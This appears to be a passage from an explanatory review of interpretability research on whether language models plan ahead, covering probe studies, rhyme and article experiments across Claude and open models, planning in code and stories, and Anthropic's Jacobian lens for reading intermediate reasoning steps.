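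Task difficulty could also explain part of the result. An easy task is likely to end in working code and remains easy throughout the run, which would explain why the scores level off above chance instead of falling to 0.5. Silva and colleagues kept each task entirely in either the training or the test set, so the probes could not rely on recognising specific tasks, but they could still recognise signs of difficulty. The researchers caution that their probes don't show whether the agents use this information.

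### How far ahead the information reaches

The distance seems to depend on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured it without probes, because a probe's score can reflect what the probe has learned as well as what the hidden state contains. They trained a separate network to compress groups of hidden states into short codes, then counted how often the codes occurred together. From these counts they calculated the *mutual information* between a code *a* for the prompt and a code *b* for a later token:

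I = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum is over all pairs of codes. It is zero if the codes are independent, and increases with how much can be inferred about one code from the other. The result also depends on how the network compresses the states, so the researchers compare values only within the same experiment.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models on several tasks. On text from an artificial grammar, the information about a token's hidden state fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. It did not steadily decline when the model had to find paths through a graph, given as a shuffled list of connections. On short paths, with two nodes between the start and the goal, the states for the prompt contained more information about the second of these nodes than the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, which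 would also have made the first step easy in the path-star puzzle.

Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy. When the model wrote one correct path, its earlier states also contained information about the other. With ordinary next-token training, those states contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on longer ones. The models did not necessarily compare two plans, since a backward search from the goal would also find both correct paths.

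Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, found that how far ahead output can be predicted may change as a model writes. They asked two models for a series of random adult heights and used the models' hidden states to predict later numbers. Predictions were good for the next number or so and quickly got worse further ahead. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, or about three numbers, they improved as the series went on. Late in the series, the hidden states accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's numbers and almost all of it in Qwen's.

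Yan and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

Their explanation is that prompts written by people differ from the text the model tends to produce, so the model is uncertain at first and relies mostly on its general expectations about answers. As it writes more, the context becomes more familiar and its plan settles. An early plan would then predict later tokens poorly because the model has replaced it by the time it writes them.

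A simpler explanation is that the series became repetitive. The researchers used greedy decoding, which often leads models into loops, and a loop is easy to predict however far ahead you look. They also fitted each regression to only 69 series, using thousands of numbers from each hidden state, so a close fit is weaker evidence than it seems.

The second experiment gives the theory mixed support. Models received 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to continue the list. When the true mean was 50, Llama's first number averaged 43.7. When Llama's own numbers replaced the 64 drawn ones, the average was 49.2, closer to the true mean, as the theory predicts. But when the true mean was −30, using its own numbers moved the average further away, from −31.8 to −34.3. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was statistically significant.

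### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues tested two explanations for why hidden states contain information about later text: the model prepared it for later (pre-caching), or it was useful straight away (breadcrumbs). To do this, they changed how a model learns.

In ordinary training, errors at later tokens change how the network processes earlier ones, which encourages pre-caching, or storing information for later use. One experiment removed this part of the training signal. In this *myopic* training, each pass can still use earlier states, but training improves it only at predicting its own next token, so nothing rewards storing information for later. If a model trained this way does almost as well as an ordinary one, then breadcrumbs, the information computed to predict each next token, are enough to help predict later tokens too.

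The first experiment used a task that requires pre-caching. At each step, a small network receives a random number *x* and a switch. If the switch is off, the network must output *x*. If the switch is on, it must output the sum of sin(10*x*) for the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer network. It is much easier to compute one sine at each step and save it for later, even though that step doesn't need it.

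The ordinary network learned to do this. Linear probes recovered sin(10*x*) from its first layer, and they could hardly have computed it from *x*, because the two have almost no linear relationship. Even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so that about 90% of the sines would never be needed, the ordinary network's error was 0.096. The myopic network's error was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 it would get by always answering zero.

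Ordinary text gave a very different result. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. For a model of this size, most of the useful information in earlier states is there because it also helped predict the next token. In another family of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size. Current models are far larger and write much longer texts, so they may well do more pre-caching, but these experiments don't show how much.

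Neither account is the same as planning. A representation of "accountant" that helps the model choose "an" is a breadcrumb, but it also counts as planning if it later causes the model to write "accountant". The network prepares the saved sines for later, but they don't count as planning because they don't commit it to any particular output.

### Predictable but not planned

Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is the main objection to treating these results as evidence of planning. Merzouk and colleagues tested a similar case by asking models to count down from a given number to zero, so the prompt almost completely determined the length of the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's average error was 5 tokens, compared with 150 for the median. This was one of the best results in the study, although the task only requires the model to write the next number at each step.

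Dong and colleagues, by contrast, say that a model exhibits "response planning" whenever a probe predicts a property of its answer well enough, though they leave open whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Hanna and Ameisen used the story task to test whether it does. They first repeated the probing experiment with 1,000 story openings, keeping only stories with one of the four most common animals. For Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at almost every layer, while guessing would score about 0.25. Scores for Qwen3 models ranged from nearly 0.6 to below 0.5.

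They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. If one story had produced a fox and the other an owl, they replaced the hidden states at the last token of the fox prompt with those from the owl prompt, at every layer, and let the model continue. This replaced everything the probe could read. If those states determined the animal, the model should now have written about an owl. Instead, it usually kept the original animal. It switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and to any different animal in fewer than 30%.

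This is strong evidence that the information at the last token did not normally decide which animal appeared. It doesn't rule out a plan, because the fox prompt's earlier hidden states were still in place, and the model could have found a plan there or chosen the fox again from the opening sentence. The replacement also worked somewhat better on Llama-3-8B than on the other models. But Hanna and Ameisen point out that the stories didn't seem to prepare for their animals either. One story introduced "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious, so backward planning isn't needed to explain those words.

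A probe can still show that information about later text is available at a given moment, and how much it adds to what can be predicted from the prompt. It can also suggest where to intervene. Merzouk and colleagues shifted Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states at layer 24 along the direction their probe had found while the model solved maths problems. Shifting them one way shortened the average answer from 227 tokens to 155, and shifting them the other way lengthened it to 283. Changes along this direction can therefore affect length, but the model may not use the direction without the intervention. The researchers didn't try random directions for comparison, and the method worked poorly at the two other layers they tested.

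For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. A company that runs a chatbot can schedule its computers more efficiently if it knows which answers will be long, even if the model has planned none of them.

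## Changing a planned word and watching the text before it

The planned word is only two tokens away in the accountant sentence, but it may be eight tokens away in a rhyming couplet, which leaves the model room to prepare for it in the words between. Researchers have therefore run many intervention experiments on couplets. The clearest evidence of planning comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Results for smaller, open models conflict.

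### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and asked it to complete a rhyming couplet. The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, getting as far as "starving" before selecting a word that fit the sentence and rhymed with "grab it", or it could have planned, selecting "rabbit" first and then writing a line that led to it.

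To find "rabbit" in the model's internal activity, the researchers first broke that activity into interpretable parts, called *features*. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the model's MLP layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any time. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, so a feature that responds to the word "rabbit" in many different texts is a "rabbit" feature. They then computed an *attribution graph*, a map of how strongly the active features influence one another and the output.

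Starting from the word "rabbit" and working backwards through the graph, they found a path with three main steps:

1. At "it", the end of the first line, features for the rhyme sound are active.
2. These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line.
3. Just before the rhyme, the "rabbit" features activate other features that make the model write "rabbit".

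The transcoder imitates the model imperfectly, so the graph is only a hypothesis about how the model works. To test it, the researchers changed the features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. Maar and colleagues give the new line as "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer contains a comparison with an animal. This fits the graph for the word "like", in which the "rabbit" features activate features that usually precede comparisons. The planned rhyme therefore influenced a word in the middle of the line, which is backward planning.

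In another test, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature from a different poem. They tried this at one token after another, and it affected the last word only when done at the line break. When they had the model write the whole line again, 500 times for each intervention, the sentence structure changed to suit the new ending.

They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line doesn't rhyme, but it prepares for its last word by mentioning a meadow. One of the lines listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the injected feature may represent the animal as well as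 the word.

The 70% figure shows that Claude can write towards a word that researchers have inserted. To show that it normally works this way, the researchers have to remove a word Claude chose itself, and the detailed evidence for that comes from the carrot couplet. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. For the rest, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or Claude may have improvised the rhymes. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are successes. We can be fairly confident that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but we don't know how often. Anthropic has since used a different tool, the Jacobian lens, to swap planned words in couplets.

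### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen used sentences like the accountant example to test five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When the right article was "a", every model chose it more than 80% of the time. That is not very impressive, because "a" is the more common article. When the right article was "an", only the largest model was right that often, and the two smallest always chose "a".

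The smaller models failed even when they could work out the later word. The prompt in another test was "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and the model should write "is" because the word after it is "1". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen then looked at the word "is" for features that represented the coming noun. They set these features to zero in sentences where the model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing them made "an" less likely in sentences that needed it, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect in sentences that needed "a", probably because a model can get those right by following its preference for the more common article. Boosting randomly selected features did not help.

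The boost also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often fail without it. When these models wrote "a" instead of "an", they had far fewer noun features active than when they wrote the correct article. They therefore seem to have the connection from the noun to the article, but often represent the noun too weakly for that connection to work.

A simpler explanation might be that the representations of "accountant" and "an" are so similar that boosting one directly boosts the other. To check, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the noun features while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, and it hurt about as often as it helped, so the noun features must work partly by activating other features. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single word spanning several tokens, but Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1".

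A model already has information about the noun when it chooses the article. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) trained probes to predict the word after the article from the hidden state the model uses to predict "a" or "an". In late layers, the correct word was among the probe's top five guesses about 90% of the time. That figure covers only cases in which the model predicted both words correctly, so it may be lower for ordinary text.

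Maar and colleagues report that even models with one billion parameters use the planned noun to choose the article before it. They tested 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using questions whose answers were an article and a noun, such as "an eye" or "a heart". For each pair of nouns, they averaged the hidden states at the question mark separately for each noun's questions, then subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference, called a *steering vector*, to the hidden state of a new question made the model more likely to give the other answer. The article also changed in all 23 models.

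The two experiments changed different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that the smallest Qwen3 models never wrote "an". A steering vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of questions. One of those differences may be that the model is already preparing to write "an" for one set and "a" for the other. Adding the vector could then change the article directly rather than through the noun. Hanna and Ameisen selected features that represented the noun itself, so their result is better evidence that the noun affects the article.

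### Whether the words before a rhyme prepare for it

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. They gave the Qwen3 models 985 first lines, and the largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. The model followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. About halfway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line became active and made the model attend to the end of the first line. That brought the "-ayed" sound into the second line, where it eventually led to "laid".

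They next suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and some words in the middle of the line also changed. To test whether these words suited the new rhyme better, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and changed lines and had the model complete each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about as often after the original words as after the changed ones. The changed words therefore did not suit the new rhyme any better, and Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models do not plan backwards here.

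Maar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a different test. They made steering vectors for ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light", and added one at a single token near the end of the first line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers then removed the first line and the last word, leaving "Soaring above bathed in a golden", and had the model complete that. If the middle words prepare for the rhyme, the model should often end the line with the same rhyme without seeing the first line. All 23 models did so more often than chance, and they recovered the new rhyme from steered lines about as often as they recovered the usual rhyme from ordinary lines.

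Both studies tested Qwen3 models, so the disagreement can't be entirely about which models plan. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model could still see the first line, and the researchers were still steering it towards the new rhyme. It could therefore rhyme almost regardless of the words in the middle, which makes any preparation in those words hard to detect. Maar and colleagues removed both aids, so their test is more sensitive.

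Steering with an average over many first lines also has a weakness, because words that rhyme can share a topic. "Light", "night" and "bright" all suit a poem about the sky, so an average over 85 first lines with such endings may capture some of that imagery. Steering towards it could make the model write about something golden, and those middle words would make "light" a more likely ending even if the model had never represented it in advance. Comparing rhyme families that share a topic would show how much of the effect remains when the topic stays the same.

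The larger Qwen3 models seem to do some planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found that features for a specific word, such as "night", were active a little before the model wrote it. When they activated features like these in children's stories, the larger models sometimes added whole phrases that led up to the word, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". This depended on how strongly they activated the features.

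### The last word or the line break

A model that improvises can still rhyme by attending to "grab it" when it reaches the end of the second line and picking a word that sounds similar. If researchers change the hidden state at "it", they change the sound information the model uses, so the rhyme should change whether or not the model planned it. Maar and colleagues count this change as evidence of forward planning, but it is weak evidence. The line break is a better place to intervene because it has no sound of its own. If changing the hidden state there changes the rhyme, the model must have stored something about the rhyme at that position and used it later.

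Ma and Rui, whose couplet experiment came up earlier, compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They used *patching*, which here means replacing the model's hidden states with those from an almost identical first line that ended, for example, in "fear" instead of "fright".

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
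|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching the line break had almost no effect in the smaller models, where it produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. When Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time, patching the last word affected the rhyme up to about layer 30, and after that patching the line break did. Five attention heads were mostly responsible for moving the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Patching only what these heads carried produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for patching the whole state at the best layer. These percentages come from just five pairs of first lines, so they are not very precise, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far too large to be chance.

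Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern. Steering at the last word worked in all their models, while steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect in the four couplets they examined. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually influenced word choice only towards the end of the second line. In one couplet, steering changed the ending from "every trick" to "sun and rain". If this is planning, it covers only the last few words of the line.

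Ma and Rui measured whether the rhyme changed, but did not test whether the words in the middle of the line changed to fit it. Gemma-3-27B may store only the rhyme sound at the line break and choose the word later. That would be less planning than the evidence shows for Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for particular words influenced the words that came before them.

### Small models at the line break

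Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to reproduce the Claude experiment in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One of his prompts was a four-line poem missing its last word. The third line ended in "about", and the fourth was "And found a hidden passage". He suppressed features for "about" and its rhymes, then injected a feature for "around" at one token at a time. Injecting it at most positions left the probability of "around" at about one in 20 million, but injecting it at the last token of the prompt raised the probability to 46%.

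The paper's first version presented this as a replication, but Jacopin corrected that claim in a note added in July 2026. The effective position in Claude was the line break, several words before the rhyme, whereas in his models it was the token immediately before the rhyme. A feature injected there can raise a word's probability without any planning.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) ran a closer test on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. This time the prompt stopped at the line break, so the models had to write the whole last line. He injected the new word at the line break and collected 8,640 lines. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, "around" appeared as the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", whose last word still rhymes with "about". In Claude, by contrast, an injected "green" usually appeared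 at the end of the line, after words that led up to it.

The choice of features may explain part of this difference. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by working backwards from rhymes that Claude had written. Jacopin lacked the tools to do that for his transcoders, so he chose the features that push the output most directly towards a word. Injecting one of these may just make the model write the word immediately.

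He therefore ran another test that didn't use features. He took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, and patched the entire hidden state in every layer at the line break from one poem to the other. Gemma 2 2B switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. This difference could easily be chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a switching rate of about 1.4%.

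This is strong evidence that Gemma 2 2B does not rely on information at the line break to produce the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model never plans, because the patch left the last word of the third line untouched. The model could attend to that word from anywhere in the fourth line and start preparing for the rhyme partway through, as the larger Qwen3 models seem to do in a few couplets. Jacopin likewise says that his tests did not recover a plan but do not refute one.

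### Planning in code

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, by Nainani, Watts and colleagues, also reports that Gemma 2 2B improvises its rhymes. Given the carrot line, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers found features for "habit", but these affected the output only at the end of the line.

They counted a feature as planning only if it favoured a later token and if suppressing it removed that token, changed the next token, and changed at least one token in between. They applied this test to 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve, and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 fit neither category, for example because the later token already appeared in the prompt or because suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense.

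In one task, the model had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. Its solution began by sorting the list. A feature for "sort" was already active just before the first line of code. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model started with a different variable, never sorted the digits and failed the task. The later word "sort" seems to have determined how the code began, much as "accountant" determines "an".

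Another of their examples, a program to compute tetrahedral numbers, is less convincing. The correct formula contains *n* + 2, and the researchers traced the plan for the "2" to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions. But that word almost certainly comes before the instructions mention tetrahedral numbers, so the hidden state there can't contain a plan for the formula. Suppressing the feature did change the program, but many disturbances early in a prompt might do that. Some of the 13 cases may therefore not be planning, and repeating the test with random features would help.

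Nainani and colleagues also tested the base version of the model, before instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and when the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature, the model produced the right formula. They conclude that instruction tuning mainly helps a model choose between plans. This fits the results of Maar and colleagues, in which instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on planning than base models.

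### Why the results disagree

| Study | Models | Intervention | What counts as planning | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress or inject features for a word | The ending changes, and so do the words before it | Plans some rhymes |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Weaken or boost features for a noun or rhyme | The words before the ending change to suit it | Plans articles, reliably only in the largest; little planning in couplets |
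| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion | Add a steering vector | The words before the ending make it more likely | All plan |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Patch the last word or line break | Patching changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B uses the line break |
| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | Inject a word or patch the line break | The rhyme changes | No plan found at the line break |
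| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Suppress features for a later token | The next, intermediate and later tokens all change | Plans in 13 of 60 code tasks; improvises the carrot couplet |

Maar and colleagues found that 23 models plan rhymes, including Gemma 2 2B, but neither Nainani and colleagues nor Jacopin found such a plan in Gemma 2 2B. Model size can't explain a disagreement about the same model, so at least part of the dispute must come from how the researchers tested it and what they counted as planning.

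The effect of the intervention's position is the best tested. Ma and Rui, and separately Maar and colleagues, compared intervening at the last word with intervening at the line break in the same models, and the choice greatly changed the results in most of them. Researchers who intervene only at the line break will conclude that most open models have no plan. Intervening at the last word will work in nearly all of them, but it may only change the sound that an improviser would look back at. This accounts for much of the apparent conflict between Jacopin's findings and those of Maar and colleagues.

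Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were better at choosing "an" and at adding phrases that led up to a word. But Gemma 2 9B uses the line break and the larger Llama-3.1-70B does not, so differences in architecture or training must also play a part. Nobody has identified which ones. Outside researchers can't test what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku different, because Anthropic has not released the model or its transcoder.

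Researchers have only partly tested whether the results depend on the method. For the largest model in each family, Ma and Rui got the same overall result from steering vectors as from patching. Jacopin found nothing at the line break of Gemma 2 2B, and his patching test makes it unlikely that this was merely because he had the wrong features. But the details of a method can matter a great deal. In one small Qwen3 model, he multiplied the probability of the target word by 3.5 with one feature and by more than 33,000 with another, though even then it stayed below 1%. He also repeated the steering experiment of Maar and colleagues on a few models. The rhyming rate of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 60% to 30%, as expected, but that of Gemma 2 2B rose. The steering vectors were about ten times as long in Gemma 2 2B as in Llama 3.2 3B, so the same setting can steer one model weakly and another very strongly.

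The definitions are the least tested explanation, though they would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could run both tests, one keeping the first line and one removing it, on the same steered couplets. If the middle words were found to prepare for the rhyme only in the test that removes the first line, the two groups would be describing the same behavior in different ways.

Current evidence suggests that the words small models write before a rhyme make that rhyme more likely, and that these models sometimes prepare for a later token in code. There is little evidence that they choose a particular rhyming word before starting the line, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit".

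### Stories and arguments

A rhyme is unusually convenient to plan because it is a single word at the end of a short line, and the first line determines its sound. In a detective story, the murderer's identity should influence clues that appear hundreds of words before it is revealed, and a writer could reveal it in countless ways, so there is no single word to suppress. A model could also write suggestive details before choosing a murderer, then pick whichever suspect fits them best. The finished story might look planned even though the model had improvised it. Similarly, a model writing an argument might have its conclusion ready from the start or arrive at whatever its earlier points happen to support.

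Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, looked for information about upcoming events in 2,000 stories by four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. A language model divided each story into about 12 events and labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes on the hidden states predicted the types of at least the next four events better than guesses based on how often each type occurred overall. But they clearly outperformed predictions from the text alone only for the next event. For later events, the probes may have been picking up what any reader could guess, such as that a quarrel will probably lead to more trouble between the characters.

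The researchers also steered OLMo-3.1-32B by pushing its hidden states towards or away from events that change relationships. At a fairly high strength, steering towards these events raised their share by 17 percentage points, and steering away lowered it by 24. The signal was equally readable in Gemma-4-31B, but steering with it gave no such control, and strong steering in either direction damaged the stories.

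Even the success in OLMo is not evidence of a planned plot, because Jung and colleagues applied the push at every token. A model that improvised each event would also write more about relationships under the same constant push. The event types are also very broad, so a model could represent that a relationship will change without representing who will betray whom.

A closer equivalent of the rabbit experiment would change the model's representation of the murderer once, early in a detective story. If the model then planted different clues and went on to name a different murderer, it would have planned at least that part of the plot.

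## Reasoning and changes of mind inside a forward pass

The rhyme experiments show that Claude can choose a word before it writes the line leading up to it. They don't show whether a model can reason through several steps, or replace one choice with another, before it writes a token. Both would have to happen between the first and last layers of a forward pass. In July 2026, Anthropic published a tool for reading those layers, the *Jacobian lens*. It has produced good evidence that Claude models take a few reasoning steps without writing them down, and much weaker evidence that they change their minds within a forward pass.

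### How the Jacobian lens works

The network converts hidden states into token scores only at the end, so the middle layers are hard to read. One shortcut, the *logit lens*, applies that final conversion directly to a middle layer, skipping the layers after it. This works fairly well in late layers but often produces gibberish in earlier ones, because the network encodes the same concepts differently there.

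The Jacobian lens adds a translation step. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers built the translation by calculating how small changes to a hidden state affect the final layer. Suppose that raising one number in a middle layer by 0.01 raises a number in the final layer by 0.02 in one text and by 0.04 in another. The effects per unit are 2 and 4, so the average is 3. The researchers calculated such averages for every pair of numbers, using a thousand texts and counting effects on later positions as well as the current one. This gives a matrix for each layer ℓ:

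J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the hidden state at layer ℓ and token position t, and the fraction is the change in the final state per unit of change in the earlier one. To read a hidden state *h*, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual conversion into token probabilities:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

The norm step rescales the numbers, *W* gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If J(ℓ) left *h* unchanged, this procedure would be the logit lens.

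The top words on the resulting list are those that such a state generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, though the model may never say them in this particular text. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the two lenses on Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B, using a prompt about "the animal that spins webs". The Jacobian lens ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, while "spider" appears in the logit lens only after layer 26.

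The lens also gives each token a direction in every layer, which researchers can use to intervene on the model. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measure how strongly each token's direction is present in the hidden state, then exchange the two amounts and leave the rest unchanged. Typically about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. The Anthropic researchers use the term *J-space* for the part of the hidden state that such a small set can account for. The J-space makes up less than a tenth of the variation in the model's hidden states.

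### Steps the model never writes

Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 immediately answers 49. At the last token of the prompt, 21 first ranks first in the lens readout about 71% of the way through the network's layers, 42 does so at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers.

To check this without the lens, the researchers averaged the model's hidden states over many sums in which an intermediate result had a different value, then used the difference to alter one layer at a time. Replacing 21 changed the answer only at around layer 71. Replacing 42 worked around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers.

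They also used the lens to swap parts of the same sum in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each of these swaps made a new answer the model's top prediction:

| Swap | What the model then had to work out | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

The first two rows are the most convincing. The researchers inserted the same number both times, and the answer depended on which step it replaced, so the later steps must have operated on it. Swapping 4 or 17, the numbers in the first addition, had almost no effect, which suggests that the model adds them in a part of its hidden states that the lens doesn't read.

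Questions about facts gave similar results. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't name an animal, but the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such *two-hop* questions, in which the model needs one unstated fact to find another, the answer matching the swapped-in word ranked first 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

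Swapping the unstated animal took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has the number. If the direction for "ant" already contained a little of "6", so that swapping animals inserted the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth.

The lens also picks up planned rhymes. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 normally wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the model was planning backward from the rhyme, as in the rabbit couplet. This is only one couplet, and the researchers changed the plan themselves, so it doesn't show that the model ever replaces a plan on its own.

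These swaps work better for some concepts than for others. A single swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, ordinary swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and swaps of double strength in 101. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between numbers in none. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

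Results from outside Anthropic are mixed. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B with two collaborators. He reports the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Swaps between languages worked, but the tests on arithmetic and poetry failed. On two-hop questions, swapping the final answer always did better than swapping the unstated fact, so those results are not evidence that Qwen reasons in two steps.

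Nanda suggests that Qwen may be less capable, that his team may have made mistakes, and that the team's two-hop questions may have been too easy. If "France" and "Paris" have closely related representations, a model can get from one to the other without much of an intermediate step. He still believes that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory, mainly because of the Claude experiments. That seems reasonable for Claude, where several methods give consistent results on the arithmetic. It is still unclear how many other models do the same.

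### Information the model uses without the lens showing it

Claude can break lines at the right width without the width appearing in the lens. Anthropic researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 different tasks on eleven passages with lines of a fixed width. When it just continued a passage, no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not change where the model broke the line.

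When the model was asked for the width of one passage, numbers appeared in the lens and it answered 46. The same swap changed the answer to 65. When it was asked for only the first letter of the width, numbers appeared at even more positions, though the model never wrote one. It answered "F", for "forty-six", and the swap changed the answer to "S".

A related experiment used passages in Spanish and other languages. The name of the language appeared in the lens for every task, but the model relied on it only for some. After that name was swapped from Spanish to French, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

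Like a probe, the lens can therefore show a word that does not affect the output. It can also miss information the model is using. If the lens shows no planned word, the model may still have a plan in some other form, particularly for tasks as common in its training text as line wrapping.

### How much a model can work out without writing

To find out what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They spared any word among the model's ten likeliest next tokens, because deleting the answer itself would have proved little. The effects on Sonnet 4.5 varied greatly between tasks:

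| Almost unaffected, even by the heaviest removal | Fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Two-hop questions |
| Judging sentiment | Analogies |
| Judging grammar | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Finding the odd one out | Translation and summaries |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions |
| | Writing sonnets |

The heaviest removal reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It changed most ordinary next-token predictions much less, so the drop in accuracy was not simply due to general damage to the model.

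School maths problems give the most direct comparison between silent and written reasoning. Removing the J-space hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers attribute this to the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in its hidden states.

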